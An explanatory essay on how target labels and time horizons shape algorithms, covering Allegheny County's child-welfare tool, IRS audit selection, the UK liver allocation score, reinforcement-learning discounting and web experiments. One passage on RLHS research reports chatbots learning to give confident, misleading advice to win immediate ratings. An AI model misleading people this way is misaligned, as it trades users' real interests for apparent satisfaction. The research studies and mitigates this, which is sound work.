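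Erin Dalton, then a deputy director at the department, told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) that officials' real concern was serious abuse and neglect, which had no perfect predictor. The county does not always distinguish between the predictor and the harm itself. Its current web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years".

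The first version of the tool used two labels, each with its own model. One model predicted removal, and the other predicted whether somebody would report a child again within two years after the county had decided not to investigate. Staff saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the report. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) explains why the developers dropped the second label from the next version. Repeated reports could come from a custody dispute. Reporting was also the most racially disproportionate stage of the process, so the model tended to overrepresent Black children. Staff found the re-report model's high-scoring cases less worth investigating, and the model added nothing to the removal model when the developers compared the scores with hospital injuries. The developers changed the inputs and the type of model at the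 same time, so their results do not isolate the effect of the label.

Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge that a model of removals may predict how the agency responds to a family instead of how much danger a child is in. They checked hospital records and found that children the tool classed as high-risk had 1.73 times the odds of a later hospital or emergency visit for an injury, compared with other children. This is some evidence that the label reflects real harm, but the ratio was 1.89 for non-Black children and only 1.41 for Black children. The researchers also looked at cancer, which neglect should not cause, and found no strong relationship overall. But among non-Black children, the odds of a cancer visit were 1.68 times as high in the high-risk group, so part of their injury result may reflect something other than harm, such as how often their families used the hospital.

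#### Changing the specification but keeping the label

In *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its collaborators audited a version of the tool in use in 2021. They kept removal as the label and varied other design choices, including how to combine the scores of several children.

The tool scores each child separately, but staff see one result for the whole household, based mainly on the highest score. The ACLU gives the example of three children aged 5, 10 and 15 with scores of 5, 10 and 18 respectively. Even if the report concerns only the five-year-old, the family counts as high-risk, because one child has a score of at least 18 and at least one is under 16. When the auditors looked at children's individual scores, they found similar percentages of Black and non-Black families at most score levels. Under the household rule, 33% of Black households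 were high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. Black households also received higher scores on average than non-Black households of the same size, so family size does not account for the gap.

The choice of inputs made less difference. When the auditors retrained the model without juvenile probation records, its accuracy fell from 0.739 to 0.737, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Accuracy was also 0.737 when they removed every feature that recorded whether a family member had ever been in jail, on probation or eligible for public benefits. In reports that named at least five people, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others. Removing the family members' records of jail, probation and benefits eligibility narrowed that gap from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6. The county would therefore have lost little accuracy by dropping those features,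 but most of the disparity would have remained. The audit did not test a different label.

#### The replies from the county and the developers

The auditors asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when they published. County officials and one of the developers have answered similar criticism elsewhere. Ho and Burke (2023) reported in *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare* that the Justice Department was looking into whether the tool discriminated against disabled parents. The county told them that disability-related data helped to predict removal, and that parents with disabilities might need extra services. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's developers, said in ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* that she knew of no child-welfare risk assessment that ignored parents' mental health and substance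 use. She added that the tool was only advisory.

The reply about disability does not fully answer the objection, which is partly about the label. If the agency is quicker to remove children from disabled parents than from other parents who pose the same danger, disability will predict removal even if disabled parents are no more dangerous. The claim that the tool is advisory has more support. A high-risk result makes investigation the default, but supervisors can override it, and in an early study they overrode it in about a quarter of cases. When a technical fault caused the tool to display wrong scores, staff decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones.

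In its main defence of the tool, the county's 2024 review cites a study that compared decisions before and after the tool's introduction, with unaffected reports as a control. Among the highest-risk reports, the gap between the shares of Black and White children whom the county investigated fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. This is compatible with the ACLU's finding, because the county's figure compares children who all have high scores, while the ACLU counted how many households of each race receive a high-risk classification. Staff can treat families with the same score alike and still investigate more Black families, if the label gives Black families higher scores than the danger to their children warrants. The hospital's tool also treated equal scores equally. Allegheny County has no measure of harm as direct as a count of chronic conditions, so it is much harder to say whether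 its label has the same fault.

### When the wanted outcome never happens

Even a perfectly recorded outcome of the right kind can be the wrong target. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) discusses a team in the mid-1990s, including the computer scientist Rich Caruana, that wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The team trained a neural network that predicted death well. A second method then produced readable rules from the same data, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The likely explanation, according to doctors, was that they knew asthma was dangerous and often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. A hospital that followed the predictions would have given asthmatics low priority for admission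 and taken away the care that kept their death rate low.

The records accurately showed who died under the care patients actually received, but the doctors wanted to know how likely each patient was to die if all patients received the same care. Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias. It would count as label bias on Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' broad definition, but Tal separates the two because the remedies differ. Obermeyer and colleagues could replace spending with a record of illness, but no hospital has a record of what would have happened to asthmatics under ordinary care. More data from the same hospital would repeat the same pattern, and creating the missing record would mean withholding treatment from asthmatics.

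The sign condition applies here as well. Patients with asthma died less often in the records than otherwise similar patients but, if the doctors were right, would have died more often under equal care. Leaving asthma out of a linear model would then improve its predictions of deaths under equal care, although it would still underestimate the danger to asthmatics by treating them like everyone else. To rank them correctly, designers need an estimate of how much the extra care helped. Tal recommends stating which conditions are supposed to be equal, estimating how far the real records depart from them, and reporting the remaining uncertainty. Physicists do this with atomic clocks. The definition of the second assumes a caesium atom free from all disturbance, which no laboratory can produce, so they calculate how far each clock departs from that ideal.

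The second version of the child-welfare tool has a similar gap because its developers trained it only on reports that the county had investigated. Its label records what happened to children after the agency stepped in, but staff deciding whether to investigate also need to know what would happen if they did nothing.

### The case for convenient labels

Designers have sensible reasons to choose a label like spending. Insurers already have large amounts of spending data in a common unit, whereas health has many dimensions and no single agreed measure. Outsiders can also audit such labels, because two people can check what a patient cost, or whether a judge removed a child from home, and reach the same answer. If caseworkers rated how much harm each child had suffered, someone would have to audit those ratings too.

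The alternatives can have the same fault as the label they replace. A count of chronic conditions depends on diagnosis, and people who see doctors less often may have fewer diagnoses. Tal notes that American doctors tend to diagnose skin cancer later in Black patients, so biopsy records may contain too few of their early cases. If chronic conditions are also underdiagnosed in Black patients, the health gap in Obermeyer and colleagues' study is an underestimate, and even the model trained on those conditions would select too few Black patients.

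For some purposes, cost is the right quantity to predict. An insurer that wants to set aside enough money for next year needs to predict what it will spend, including the effects of unequal access to care, and the hospital's tool did this about equally well for both races. A tax agency can make a similar argument for choosing audits by the revenue they bring in. Care-management programmes are a mixed case. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that saving money is one aim of these programmes, and that the patients with the highest future costs might benefit most from them.

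This defence is weaker for total cost. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care-management programmes increase spending on primary care and help at home, and do not reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital. Avoidable cost fits that purpose better, and hospitals can calculate it from the same insurance claims. In the retraining experiment, switching to avoidable cost raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%, more than half the increase produced by predicting illness directly.

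## Three definitions of the target in United States tax audits

Like the hospital, a tax agency can examine only a small share of cases, so it ranks them and works down the list. Two overlapping research teams, working with the United States Treasury, simulated such rankings with different targets while keeping the taxpayers, inputs and type of model the same. They varied which errors count, whether to rank by the probability or the size of an error, and whether to account for the cost of an audit. For the first two choices, they also kept the number of audits fixed, so any change in who is selected for audit comes from the target.

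### Random audits and estimated race

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, mostly audits returns that look suspicious, so the results show little about the returns it doesn't audit. But the IRS also runs a research programme in which it examines randomly chosen returns almost line by line. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses 71,878 of these research audits from tax years 2010 to 2014. Because auditors had looked for every error on each return, the researchers could work out what any other way of choosing returns would have found. Research audits miss some evasion, mainly among the very rich.

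Tax returns don't ask about race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated it from each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood. Their method combines the three clues using Bayes' rule and assumes that they are independent among people of the same race. It gives each taxpayer a probability of being Black. Someone with a probability of 70% then counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one, and the estimated audit rate for Black taxpayers is

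Σ bᵢYᵢ / Σ bᵢ,

where bᵢ is the probability that taxpayer i is Black, and Yᵢ is 1 if the IRS audited the return and 0 if it did not.

This estimate understates the racial gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other people with the same estimated probability. A second estimate, the slope of a line relating audits to the probabilities, overstates the gap if people with distinctively Black names and neighbourhoods face more audits for other reasons, such as poverty. The researchers matched 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that include race, and found both biases. They concluded that the true gap lies between the two estimates, meaning that in 2014 the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

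### Which errors count

In the researchers' preferred breakdown, at least 70% of this gap comes from unequal audit rates among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). This credit supports low- and middle-income workers, and in 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 for a family with three or more children. It is refundable, so the government pays it even to people who owe no tax. The IRS audited about 1.45% of claimants. Software that did not use race chose most of the audited returns.

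Claimants can underpay by claiming credits they are not entitled to, by understating their income, or in other ways. Elzayn and colleagues trained one model to predict the dollars of overclaimed refundable credits and another to predict all underreported tax. Both were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers selected the 1.45% of claimants with the highest predictions from each model. For comparison, they ranked claimants by their actual errors, which no agency could know in advance.

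| How claimants are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Actual total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reverses which group faces more audits. The table uses the estimate that tends to understate racial gaps, and the gaps are wider in both directions under the other estimate. Black taxpayers filed about 21% of EITC claims and received 43% of EITC audits, according to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023), an article about an earlier version of the research. At the rates in the table, they would receive about 40% of audits under the credit model and about 6% under the total-tax model.

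The reversal happens because the two models detect different mistakes. Refundable credits depend heavily on children, so large overclaims usually involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. Auditors found at least one such error on 26.6% of Black claimants' returns and 16.3% of other claimants'. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that family structure is part of the reason. Black parents are less likely to be married, and people cannot claim an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child.

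Overclaimed credits cannot exceed the maximum credit, but there is no limit to how much income a person can hide. The largest total errors come mainly from people with substantial business income who conceal so much of it that they appear to qualify for the EITC. These people are disproportionately non-Black: 0.05% of Black claimants were among the top 1% of business-income understatements, compared with 0.21% of other claimants. Black claimants' errors tend to be larger across most of the range, but an agency that audits 1.45% of claimants selects only those with the largest errors.

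At least 90% of audits would go to different people under the credit and total-tax targets, because returns with substantial business income, which the IRS defines as gross receipts above $25,000, would make up 3% of audits under the credit target and 93% under the total-tax target. About 90% of the returns on each model's list contain some underreporting (89.1% for credits and 90.2% for total tax), so the share of audits that find an error gives no reason to prefer either target. The amounts found differ much more. Audits under the credit target find $5,952 of total underreporting per return, compared with $10,164 under the total-tax target. Audits under the total-tax target find $2,174 of overclaimed credits per return, compared with $5,144 under the credit target.

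The choice of target explains only part of the disparity. Ranking claimants by actual overclaims produces a racial gap of 1.08 percentage points, but ranking them by predicted overclaims produces a gap of 1.75, so prediction errors widen it. Missing data may contribute. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimant is a child's parent, and the father's details are missing for 54% of Black claimants and 37% of others. When the researchers retrained the credit model without six inputs that were unevenly distributed by race, it performed about as well and the gap was substantially smaller.

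The IRS keeps its selection formula secret, so the evidence that its target contributes to the actual disparity is indirect, though still fairly strong. Government documents describe the main selection program as a search for people who do not qualify for refundable credits, and the model with that target nearly reproduces the actual audit rates for both groups.

### The probability of an error or its size

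Suppose Carla has a 90% chance of having underpaid her taxes by $2,000, and Dan has a 20% chance of having underpaid his by $20,000. If they didn't underpay, they paid the correct amount. An agency that ranks people by the probability of an error will audit Carla first. If it ranks them by expected underpayment, it will audit Dan first, because his is $4,000 (0.2 × $20,000) and hers is $1,800 (0.9 × $2,000). Predicting the probability of an error is a classification task, while predicting the amount underpaid is a regression task.

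*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn et al., 2022) compared the two for taxpayers at all income levels, using the same research audits. Vertical equity means treating people with different incomes in appropriately different ways. The classification models predicted whether a return understated tax by more than $200, and the regression models predicted the amount. The study used each ranking to select 0.644% of taxpayers, the average audit rate from 2010 to 2014. In the table, the no-change rate is the share of audits that find no significant misreport, and the dollar figures are annual.

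| Ranking | Underpaid tax found | No-change rate | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, simple linear model | $6.1bn | 12.8% | $0.21bn |
| Probability, random forest | $3.1bn | 3.5% | $0.08bn |
| Amount, random forest | $10.2bn | 23.3% | $0.50bn |
| Actual amount | $29.4bn | 0% | $0.33bn |

When the random forest predicted probabilities, it concentrated audits on lower-middle and middle incomes and selected nobody from the top fifth. Its list had almost no overlap with the returns with the largest actual underpayments. When it predicted amounts instead, audit rates rose almost steadily with income, the overlap rose to 23%, and the audits found more than three times as much tax.

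The random forest was wrong far less often than the simple linear model, which resembles the type the IRS has historically used, but it found only half as much tax. Black and colleagues suggest that misreports are easier to predict at lower incomes. If so, a model that is good at finding near-certain errors will mostly select lower-income taxpayers like Carla.

The researchers also constrained the classifier to treat income groups more equally. Requiring it to catch the same share of misreporters at every income level reduced the tax it found from $3.1 billion to $0.7 billion. A simpler rule, that audit rates must never fall as income rises, reduced the $3.1 billion by only about $50 million, but the classifier still found less than a third as much tax as the regression model.

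The argument for predicting probabilities is that it leads to fewer audits of honest taxpayers. Of the roughly 1.1 million simulated audits, about 40,000 would find nothing significant under the random forest classifier, compared with about 260,000 under the regression model. An agency may also want to deter small errors, which rarely lead to audits when returns are ranked by amount.

The $200 threshold mattered much less. Raising it to $1,000 had little effect on which income groups the classifier selected, and in the invented example Carla's likely error counts under both definitions. But a threshold of $5,000 moved audits further towards low incomes, and one of $10,000 moved them almost entirely to high incomes. This may be because mistakes about children often cost more than $5,000 in credits but less often cost $10,000. In Elzayn and colleagues' data, the largest overclaims on EITC returns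 averaged $8,191.

Stanford HAI's article presented the focus on probability as one likely cause of the racial gap among EITC claimants. In the 2024 paper, predicting probabilities instead of amounts moved audits towards Black claimants when the target was total underreported tax, but away from them when it was overclaimed credits. Elzayn and colleagues therefore doubt that this choice explains the actual gap. They also found no systematic relationship between the gap and the threshold.

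### Return per dollar of audit cost

An agency with a limited budget might instead rank returns by how much money each audit brings in per dollar spent. If auditing Carla by letter costs $25 and auditing Dan in person costs $400, Carla's audit brings in $72 per dollar and Dan's brings in $10, so Carla again ranks first.

Black and colleagues found the same pattern in the tax data. They estimated costs from examiners' hours and pay, and set a budget of $125 million, the estimated average for 2010 to 2014. Audits in the highest income group cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones, so ranking by return per dollar selected almost exclusively people with low incomes. This happened whether the model predicted probabilities or amounts, a choice that had mattered much more before the researchers divided by cost.

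For the same $125 million, ranking by predicted amount per dollar found $21.1 billion in underpaid tax, compared with $2.2 billion when the agency started with the largest predicted amounts. These figures probably overstate the return on cheap audits. The estimates of underpaid tax come from line-by-line research audits, but the costs come from ordinary audits, which often check only a few items by letter and would miss some of the same errors. The costs also leave out the time and stress that audits impose on taxpayers.

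Audit costs are low partly because of the IRS's own decisions. It audits many poorer people by mail and generally disallows the claim when someone does not reply. This takes little staff time, and the disallowed amount counts as money recovered even if the person was entitled to the credit. A target based on return per dollar therefore rewards the agency for auditing people who are unlikely to answer.

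Auditing an EITC claimant costs an average of $369.70 if the return has substantial business income and $23.09 if it does not. At the shares of business returns given earlier, moving from the credit target to total tax would raise the average cost from about $33 to about $345. The additional underreporting would be worth far more than the added cost, but the IRS has a limited number of examiners and would probably have to audit fewer claimants at first. Elzayn and colleagues report that the racial pattern stays largely the same after allowing for costs. When they held the share of business returns at its current level, the total-tax target selected more Black claimants than it did without this constraint, but still fewer than the credit target.

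### The agency's reasons and its response

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the IRS selects returns for audit in *Tax Enforcement* (2024). IRS officials told the GAO that EITC audits are narrow and quick, so the IRS can do more of them, and that EITC claims have a high rate of improper payments. Federal law requires agencies to report improper payments, and the IRS includes audits in its annual plan for reducing them. About two-thirds of EITC audits also take place before the refund goes out, so the IRS can stop a wrong payment instead of recovering it later.

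Improper payments rose from 21.9% of refundable credits in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, or about $28.1 billion, according to *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026). A government that considers paying out a dollar wrongly worse than failing to collect one has a reason to target credits. Elzayn and colleagues reply that Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other errors. The two sides therefore disagree about policy, which more accurate predictions would not settle.

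GAO criticised how the IRS measures success. The agency judges its main selection software for refundable credits chiefly by the no-change rate, which would barely distinguish a list based on credits from one based on total tax. The measure also counts many unanswered letters as errors found. Between 2017 and 2022, the IRS closed 25% to 36% of the software-selected audits because the taxpayer had not responded. IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond, so planning audits from past results could direct more audits to people who don't reply. IRS officials answered that earlier research did not suggest many nonrespondents were eligible for the credit, and that the resulting overstatement of errors was similar for Black taxpayers and others.

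Some of the agency's choices seem to matter little. Officials told GAO that an audit plan designed only to protect revenue looks much like one designed to finish audits quickly. GAO took this as a sign that the IRS might be able to pursue demographic equity without giving up other goals. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, which included leaving unanswered audits out of the no-change rate and using other performance measures, such as revenue protected.

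In 2024 the IRS replaced the scoring model in its selection software. In a pilot, the new model selected largely different returns and had a lower no-change rate, but many of the resulting audits still ended without an adequate response. The agency also substantially reduced mail audits of refundable credits starting in fiscal year 2024, as Accounting Today reported in *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias*. The reduction means fewer claimants are audited, but does not by itself change who ranks highest for audit. A Treasury watchdog's review, *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*, found that the IRS had developed and tested two new selection models but did not yet have results, and that it still needed to define its process for reducing the racial disparity.

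The IRS lost thousands of auditors and other staff, and its audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal year 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Losing staff makes it harder to switch to targeting total underreported tax, which requires more examiner time per audit. In September 2026, audits were still concentrated on the richest and poorest taxpayers, according to Hood's *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (2026). The same month, Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the IRS had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some.

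## How the time horizon changes the decision

A tax error belongs to a single year's return, but a medical treatment can affect someone for decades, so anyone who ranks patients by how much they stand to gain must decide how many years to count. The United Kingdom's system for allocating donated livers counts five years.

### A five-year measure of benefit

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, launched the liver allocation system in March 2018. It covers livers from donors who die of a brain injury, which make up about half of all donor livers, according to the charity British Liver Trust. If none of the most urgent cases takes the liver, a computer gives most of the other adults on the national list a Transplant Benefit Score, and the service offers the liver to the person who scores highest. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution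 and Allocation* (2025) defines the score as expected survival with that particular liver minus expected survival without a transplant. The calculation uses 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor.

If S₁(t) is the chance that a patient is still alive after t years with the transplant, and S₀(t) the chance without it, the score is

∫₀⁵ S₁(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S₀(t) dt.

Each integral is the average time a patient would live out of the next five years, so a patient certain to live another five years counts the same as one certain to live another forty. The figures in this invented example are expected years of life.

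| | Younger patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, with transplant | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Next five years, without | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| **Gain within five years** | **1** | **2** |
| Whole lifetime, with transplant | 34 | 13 |
| Whole lifetime, without | 4 | 3 |
| **Gain over a lifetime** | **30** | **10** |

The liver goes to the older patient under the five-year score and to the younger one if all years of life count. A moderately longer horizon would not change the order. If both patients have an 85% chance of being alive five years after a transplant, and then each face a constant yearly risk of death that matches the totals in the table, the older patient would still be ahead by about five months at ten years. The younger one would overtake only when the horizon reached nearly twelve years.

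The table's figure of 4.5 years is realistic. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, point out that about 85% of recipients survive for five years, so most groups of patients have an expected survival of around 4.5 years under the cap. The first integral is therefore nearly the same for everyone, and the ranking depends mostly on the second, survival without a transplant.

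Researchers saw this when they applied the score to 1,808 people with chronic liver disease, using synthetic data for some of the other inputs. Edinburgh's transplant unit had assessed these patients between 2002 and 2023. The older and younger patients were equally ill on three standard measures of severity. All figures in the table are medians, in days.

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
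| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Some older patients scored high enough to expect an offer even though their disease was too mild to qualify for the waiting list, while many younger patients needed very severe disease to score as high. The allocation systems in the United States and in the Eurotransplant countries of continental Europe favoured neither age group. The five-year cap explains only part of this difference. The model also predicts that younger patients will survive more than three times as long as older patients without a transplant, and the researchers warned that biases in the waiting-list data may make such predictions inaccurate.

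### Why the designers chose five years

The designers chose five years because those data were "readily available" and longer follow-up was not, according to a passage quoted by Narayanan and colleagues. In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group had objected that the cap would understate what younger patients gain and that a long wait does more harm to their careers and family life. Narayanan and colleagues do not know why the service went ahead anyway. They suggest that the developers may not have realised how large the effect would be, and note that a 2024 paper about the scheme discusses the cap as a limitation without mentioning age.

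Seven patient organisations made the same complaint in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), arguing that longer records now exist and that the score should give more weight to years beyond the fifth. In the invented example, though, the older patient still ranks higher even when the horizon is doubled.

### The evidence in the scheme's favour

The scheme was meant to reduce deaths on the waiting list as well as add years of life. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that waiting-list mortality fell significantly in the scheme's first two years and that patients lived longer after joining the list. Survival after a transplant did not worsen. Death rates on the list also became similar across age groups, which is an argument for moving some livers from younger to older patients.

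It is hard to say how much of this was due to the score itself, because the service switched from regional to national allocation at the same time. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the switch helped very ill patients in regions that had been short of livers. Later figures are also less impressive. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list was 10% to 11% before the change and has ranged from 6% to 12% since, though the pandemic disrupted some of those years.

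Critics have sometimes overstated the effect on younger people. A liver specialist told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. The transplant service replied that over three financial years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers because they had the highest score in the country, and another 285 had received them by other routes. These numbers refute the specialist's claim, but they do not show whether younger patients get fewer livers than they would under another rule.

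In *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a technical paper from November 2021, NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians simulated who would get each liver under different versions of the score, using 1,194 patient registrations and 559 donors from the scheme's first year. Under the version that their working group recommended, 38% of patients aged 17 to 39 would have got a liver, as would 31% of those in their forties and 63% of those in their sixties. The actual shares that year were 44%, 38% and 55%. The statisticians attributed the shift towards older recipients to liver cancer patients, who tend to be older and get more priority under the recommended version.

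### A baseline year that nobody had thought about

The statisticians ran these simulations because a routine update had produced unexpected results. They traced the problem to the choice of registration year for the model's reference patients, which looks purely technical. To predict survival without a transplant, the model starts from a reference patient's survival curve and adjusts it for each person's characteristics, including the year they joined the list. It uses one curve for cancer patients and another for everybody else. In the original model, the reference patients were a 57-year-old man with cancer who registered in 2009 and a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related liver disease who registered in 2006. The model treats new patients as if they had registered in the same year as the relevant reference patient.

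The table compares early and late reference years in three pairs of simulations. Cancer patients made up 21% of the simulated waiting list.

| Records behind the waiting-list model | Reference year | Deaths or removals | Livers with a cancer patient ranked first | Patient life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Earliest | 49 | 5% | 4,086 |
| Original | Latest | 49 | 5% | 4,067 |
| Updated | Earliest | 51 | 3% | 4,131 |
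| Updated | Latest | 45 | 21% | 3,740 |
| Updated, with curves based on published studies | Earliest group | 49 | 17% | 3,833 |
| Updated, with curves based on published studies | Latest group | 46 | 17% | 3,836 |

The reference year made almost no difference with the original records, but with the updated records, switching from the earliest year to the latest increased cancer patients' share of first places about sevenfold. Of the six versions, the one with updated records and the latest year had the fewest deaths but also the fewest life-years, so the best reference year was different for each of the scheme's two aims.

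The problem was that little data supported the predictions for years three to five. Within two years of joining the list, the vast majority of patients have had a transplant, died or left the list, so the records contain very few deaths after that. When the statisticians replaced the unreliable curves with ones derived from published death rates, the reference year stopped mattering, and the working group recommended a version with the new curves. The service updated the score's estimates and baseline curves in October 2022.

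The shortage of data affects the two halves of the score differently. A five-year horizon is too short to capture what a young patient gains from a transplant, but the waiting-list records are already too limited to support predictions that far ahead. A longer horizon would require extrapolating further.

### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the whole scheme in 2025. Its draft recommendations appear in *NLOS*, a response by PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (a liver disease often diagnosed before the age of 40). The draft proposed a score based on need, including quality of life, that would not use age as an unadjusted variable. Such a score would not count survival after a transplant, so it would end the cap's effect on younger patients but also give them no credit for the extra decades they could live.

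In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. The allocation policy that took effect that October still ranks patients by the Transplant Benefit Score. Changes to the scheme have been slow before. PSC Support complained that the service had left some agreed adjustments unimplemented for more than five years.

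### Discounting later rewards

A horizon need not be a sharp cut-off. In reinforcement learning, developers often let rewards count for less the later they arrive. They multiply a reward that arrives after t steps by γᵗ, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The policy then maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose a system can collect 10 points now or 15 points in five steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 15 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 8.9, so the system takes the 10. With γ = 0.95, it is worth about 11.6, so the system waits. The two options are equal when γ⁵ = 10/15, or γ ≈ 0.922. A developer might choose 0.9 or 0.95 because they are round numbers. An observer who assumes the wrong value may misread another agent's goals.

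The length of a step also affects the decision. If a developer makes the system act twice as often and leaves γ at 0.95, the same delay now takes ten steps. The discounted value of the later reward falls to 15 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 9.0, so the system chooses the reward of 10 instead. To keep the original preference, the developer would have to raise γ to the square root of 0.95, about 0.975.

In some cases the discount factor cannot change the choice. Let Cₜ be the total reward a policy has collected by step t. For bounded rewards and γ below 1, the discounted sum equals

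(1 − γ)(C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …).

A policy whose running total is never lower than another's therefore does at least as well under every discount factor and every sharp cut-off. The ranking can change only if the running totals cross, as they do here at step five, when the policy that was behind moves ahead by 15 to 10.

Gradual discounting and a sharp cut-off can also give very different answers. In the liver example, discounting each later year by 3% or 5% would leave the younger patient well ahead. The rate would have to reach roughly 14% a year to put the older patient first, as the five-year cap does.

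### Rating advice before or after its consequences

In RLHF, people usually rate advice before they can find out whether it was any good. Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot whether some headphones cancel noise, and the product page doesn't mention it. If the shopper rates the answer immediately, a confident "yes" gets five stars and an honest "I can't tell" gets three. If the shopper waits until the headphones arrive, the "yes" gets five stars if it was true and one if it was false, while the honest answer still gets three. If p is the probability that the headphones cancel noise, the "yes" averages 1 + 4p stars under delayed rating, so it beats the honest answer only when p is above a half, rather than every time.

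Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this idea with language models that gave advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Waiting for real consequences would make training very slow, so they simulated the consequences. In the standard condition, the rater scored each conversation as soon as it ended. In the other, the rater first saw a plausible outcome, such as whether the product the customer bought had the feature they wanted. Language models replaced human raters during training, and people took part in a separate evaluation.

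Training on immediate ratings made customers more satisfied at the end of the conversation but worse off in what they actually got. Training on ratings given in hindsight largely avoided this with both training algorithms tested, and the resulting models served the people in the evaluation better. The models also did better on general tests of truthfulness.

Liang and colleagues explain the result by noting that a rater who hasn't seen the outcome has to predict it, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. Showing the outcome first weakens the incentive to mislead. In their theoretical analysis, this holds even when the simulated outcomes come from the AI system's own model of the world. But the simulations covered only the near future, so the target still left out the effects of relying on a chatbot for months.

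### A software bug that raised revenue

Companies that test changes to a website face the same choice of horizon, because they usually want an answer within weeks. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012), by Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, describes an experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, so a decision based on those two measures would have favored keeping the bug. The measures rose because people had to search again to find what they wanted, and because the advertisements had become more attractive relative to the results.

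Kohavi and colleagues resolved the conflict by splitting the number of queries into parts:

queries per month = queries per session × sessions per user × number of users.

A session is a period of continuous searching. When a search engine improves, queries per session should fall because people find answers faster, and sessions per user should rise because satisfied people come back more often. Suppose someone has ten sessions a month with two queries each, for a total of 20. Worse results might raise queries per session to 2.2 and the total to 22. If the person later cuts back to eight sessions, the total drops to 17.6. A short experiment would record the increase and miss most of the decline.

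They therefore recommended sessions per user as the main measure for search experiments. It is less convenient than revenue or query counts because changes in it are small and hard to detect. Running an experiment longer helps surprisingly little, since the uncertainty about sessions per user barely shrinks over time.

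## Predicting need or predicting benefit

The British liver score ranks patients by how much a transplant would help them, whereas the American hospital's tool ranked them by estimated need. Even a model trained to predict illness instead of spending doesn't estimate how much an extra nurse would help a patient.

Need is also the usual basis for helping the poor. According to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), cash transfer programmes reached 1.36 billion people in 2020. Many of these programmes use a proxy means test, a simple model that estimates how poor a household is from facts that officials can easily collect. The money then goes to the households estimated to be poorest.

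### Two outcomes for each person

Let Y(0) be the outcome a person would have without help, and Y(1) the outcome the same person would have with it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, and the effect of the help is Y(1) − Y(0). A need score estimates Y(0), and a benefit score estimates the effect.

Suppose an employment agency has one place on a training course. Without the course, Ella has an 80% risk of long-term unemployment and Farid has a 40% risk. The course would lower Ella's risk by 2 percentage points, to 78%, and Farid's by 15 points, to 25%. Ranking by need gives the place to Ella, while ranking by benefit gives it to Farid. The course would prevent two cases of long-term unemployment among 100 people like Ella, compared with 15 among 100 people like Farid. An agency that still prefers Ella must value each point off her risk at least 7.5 times as much as a point off his.

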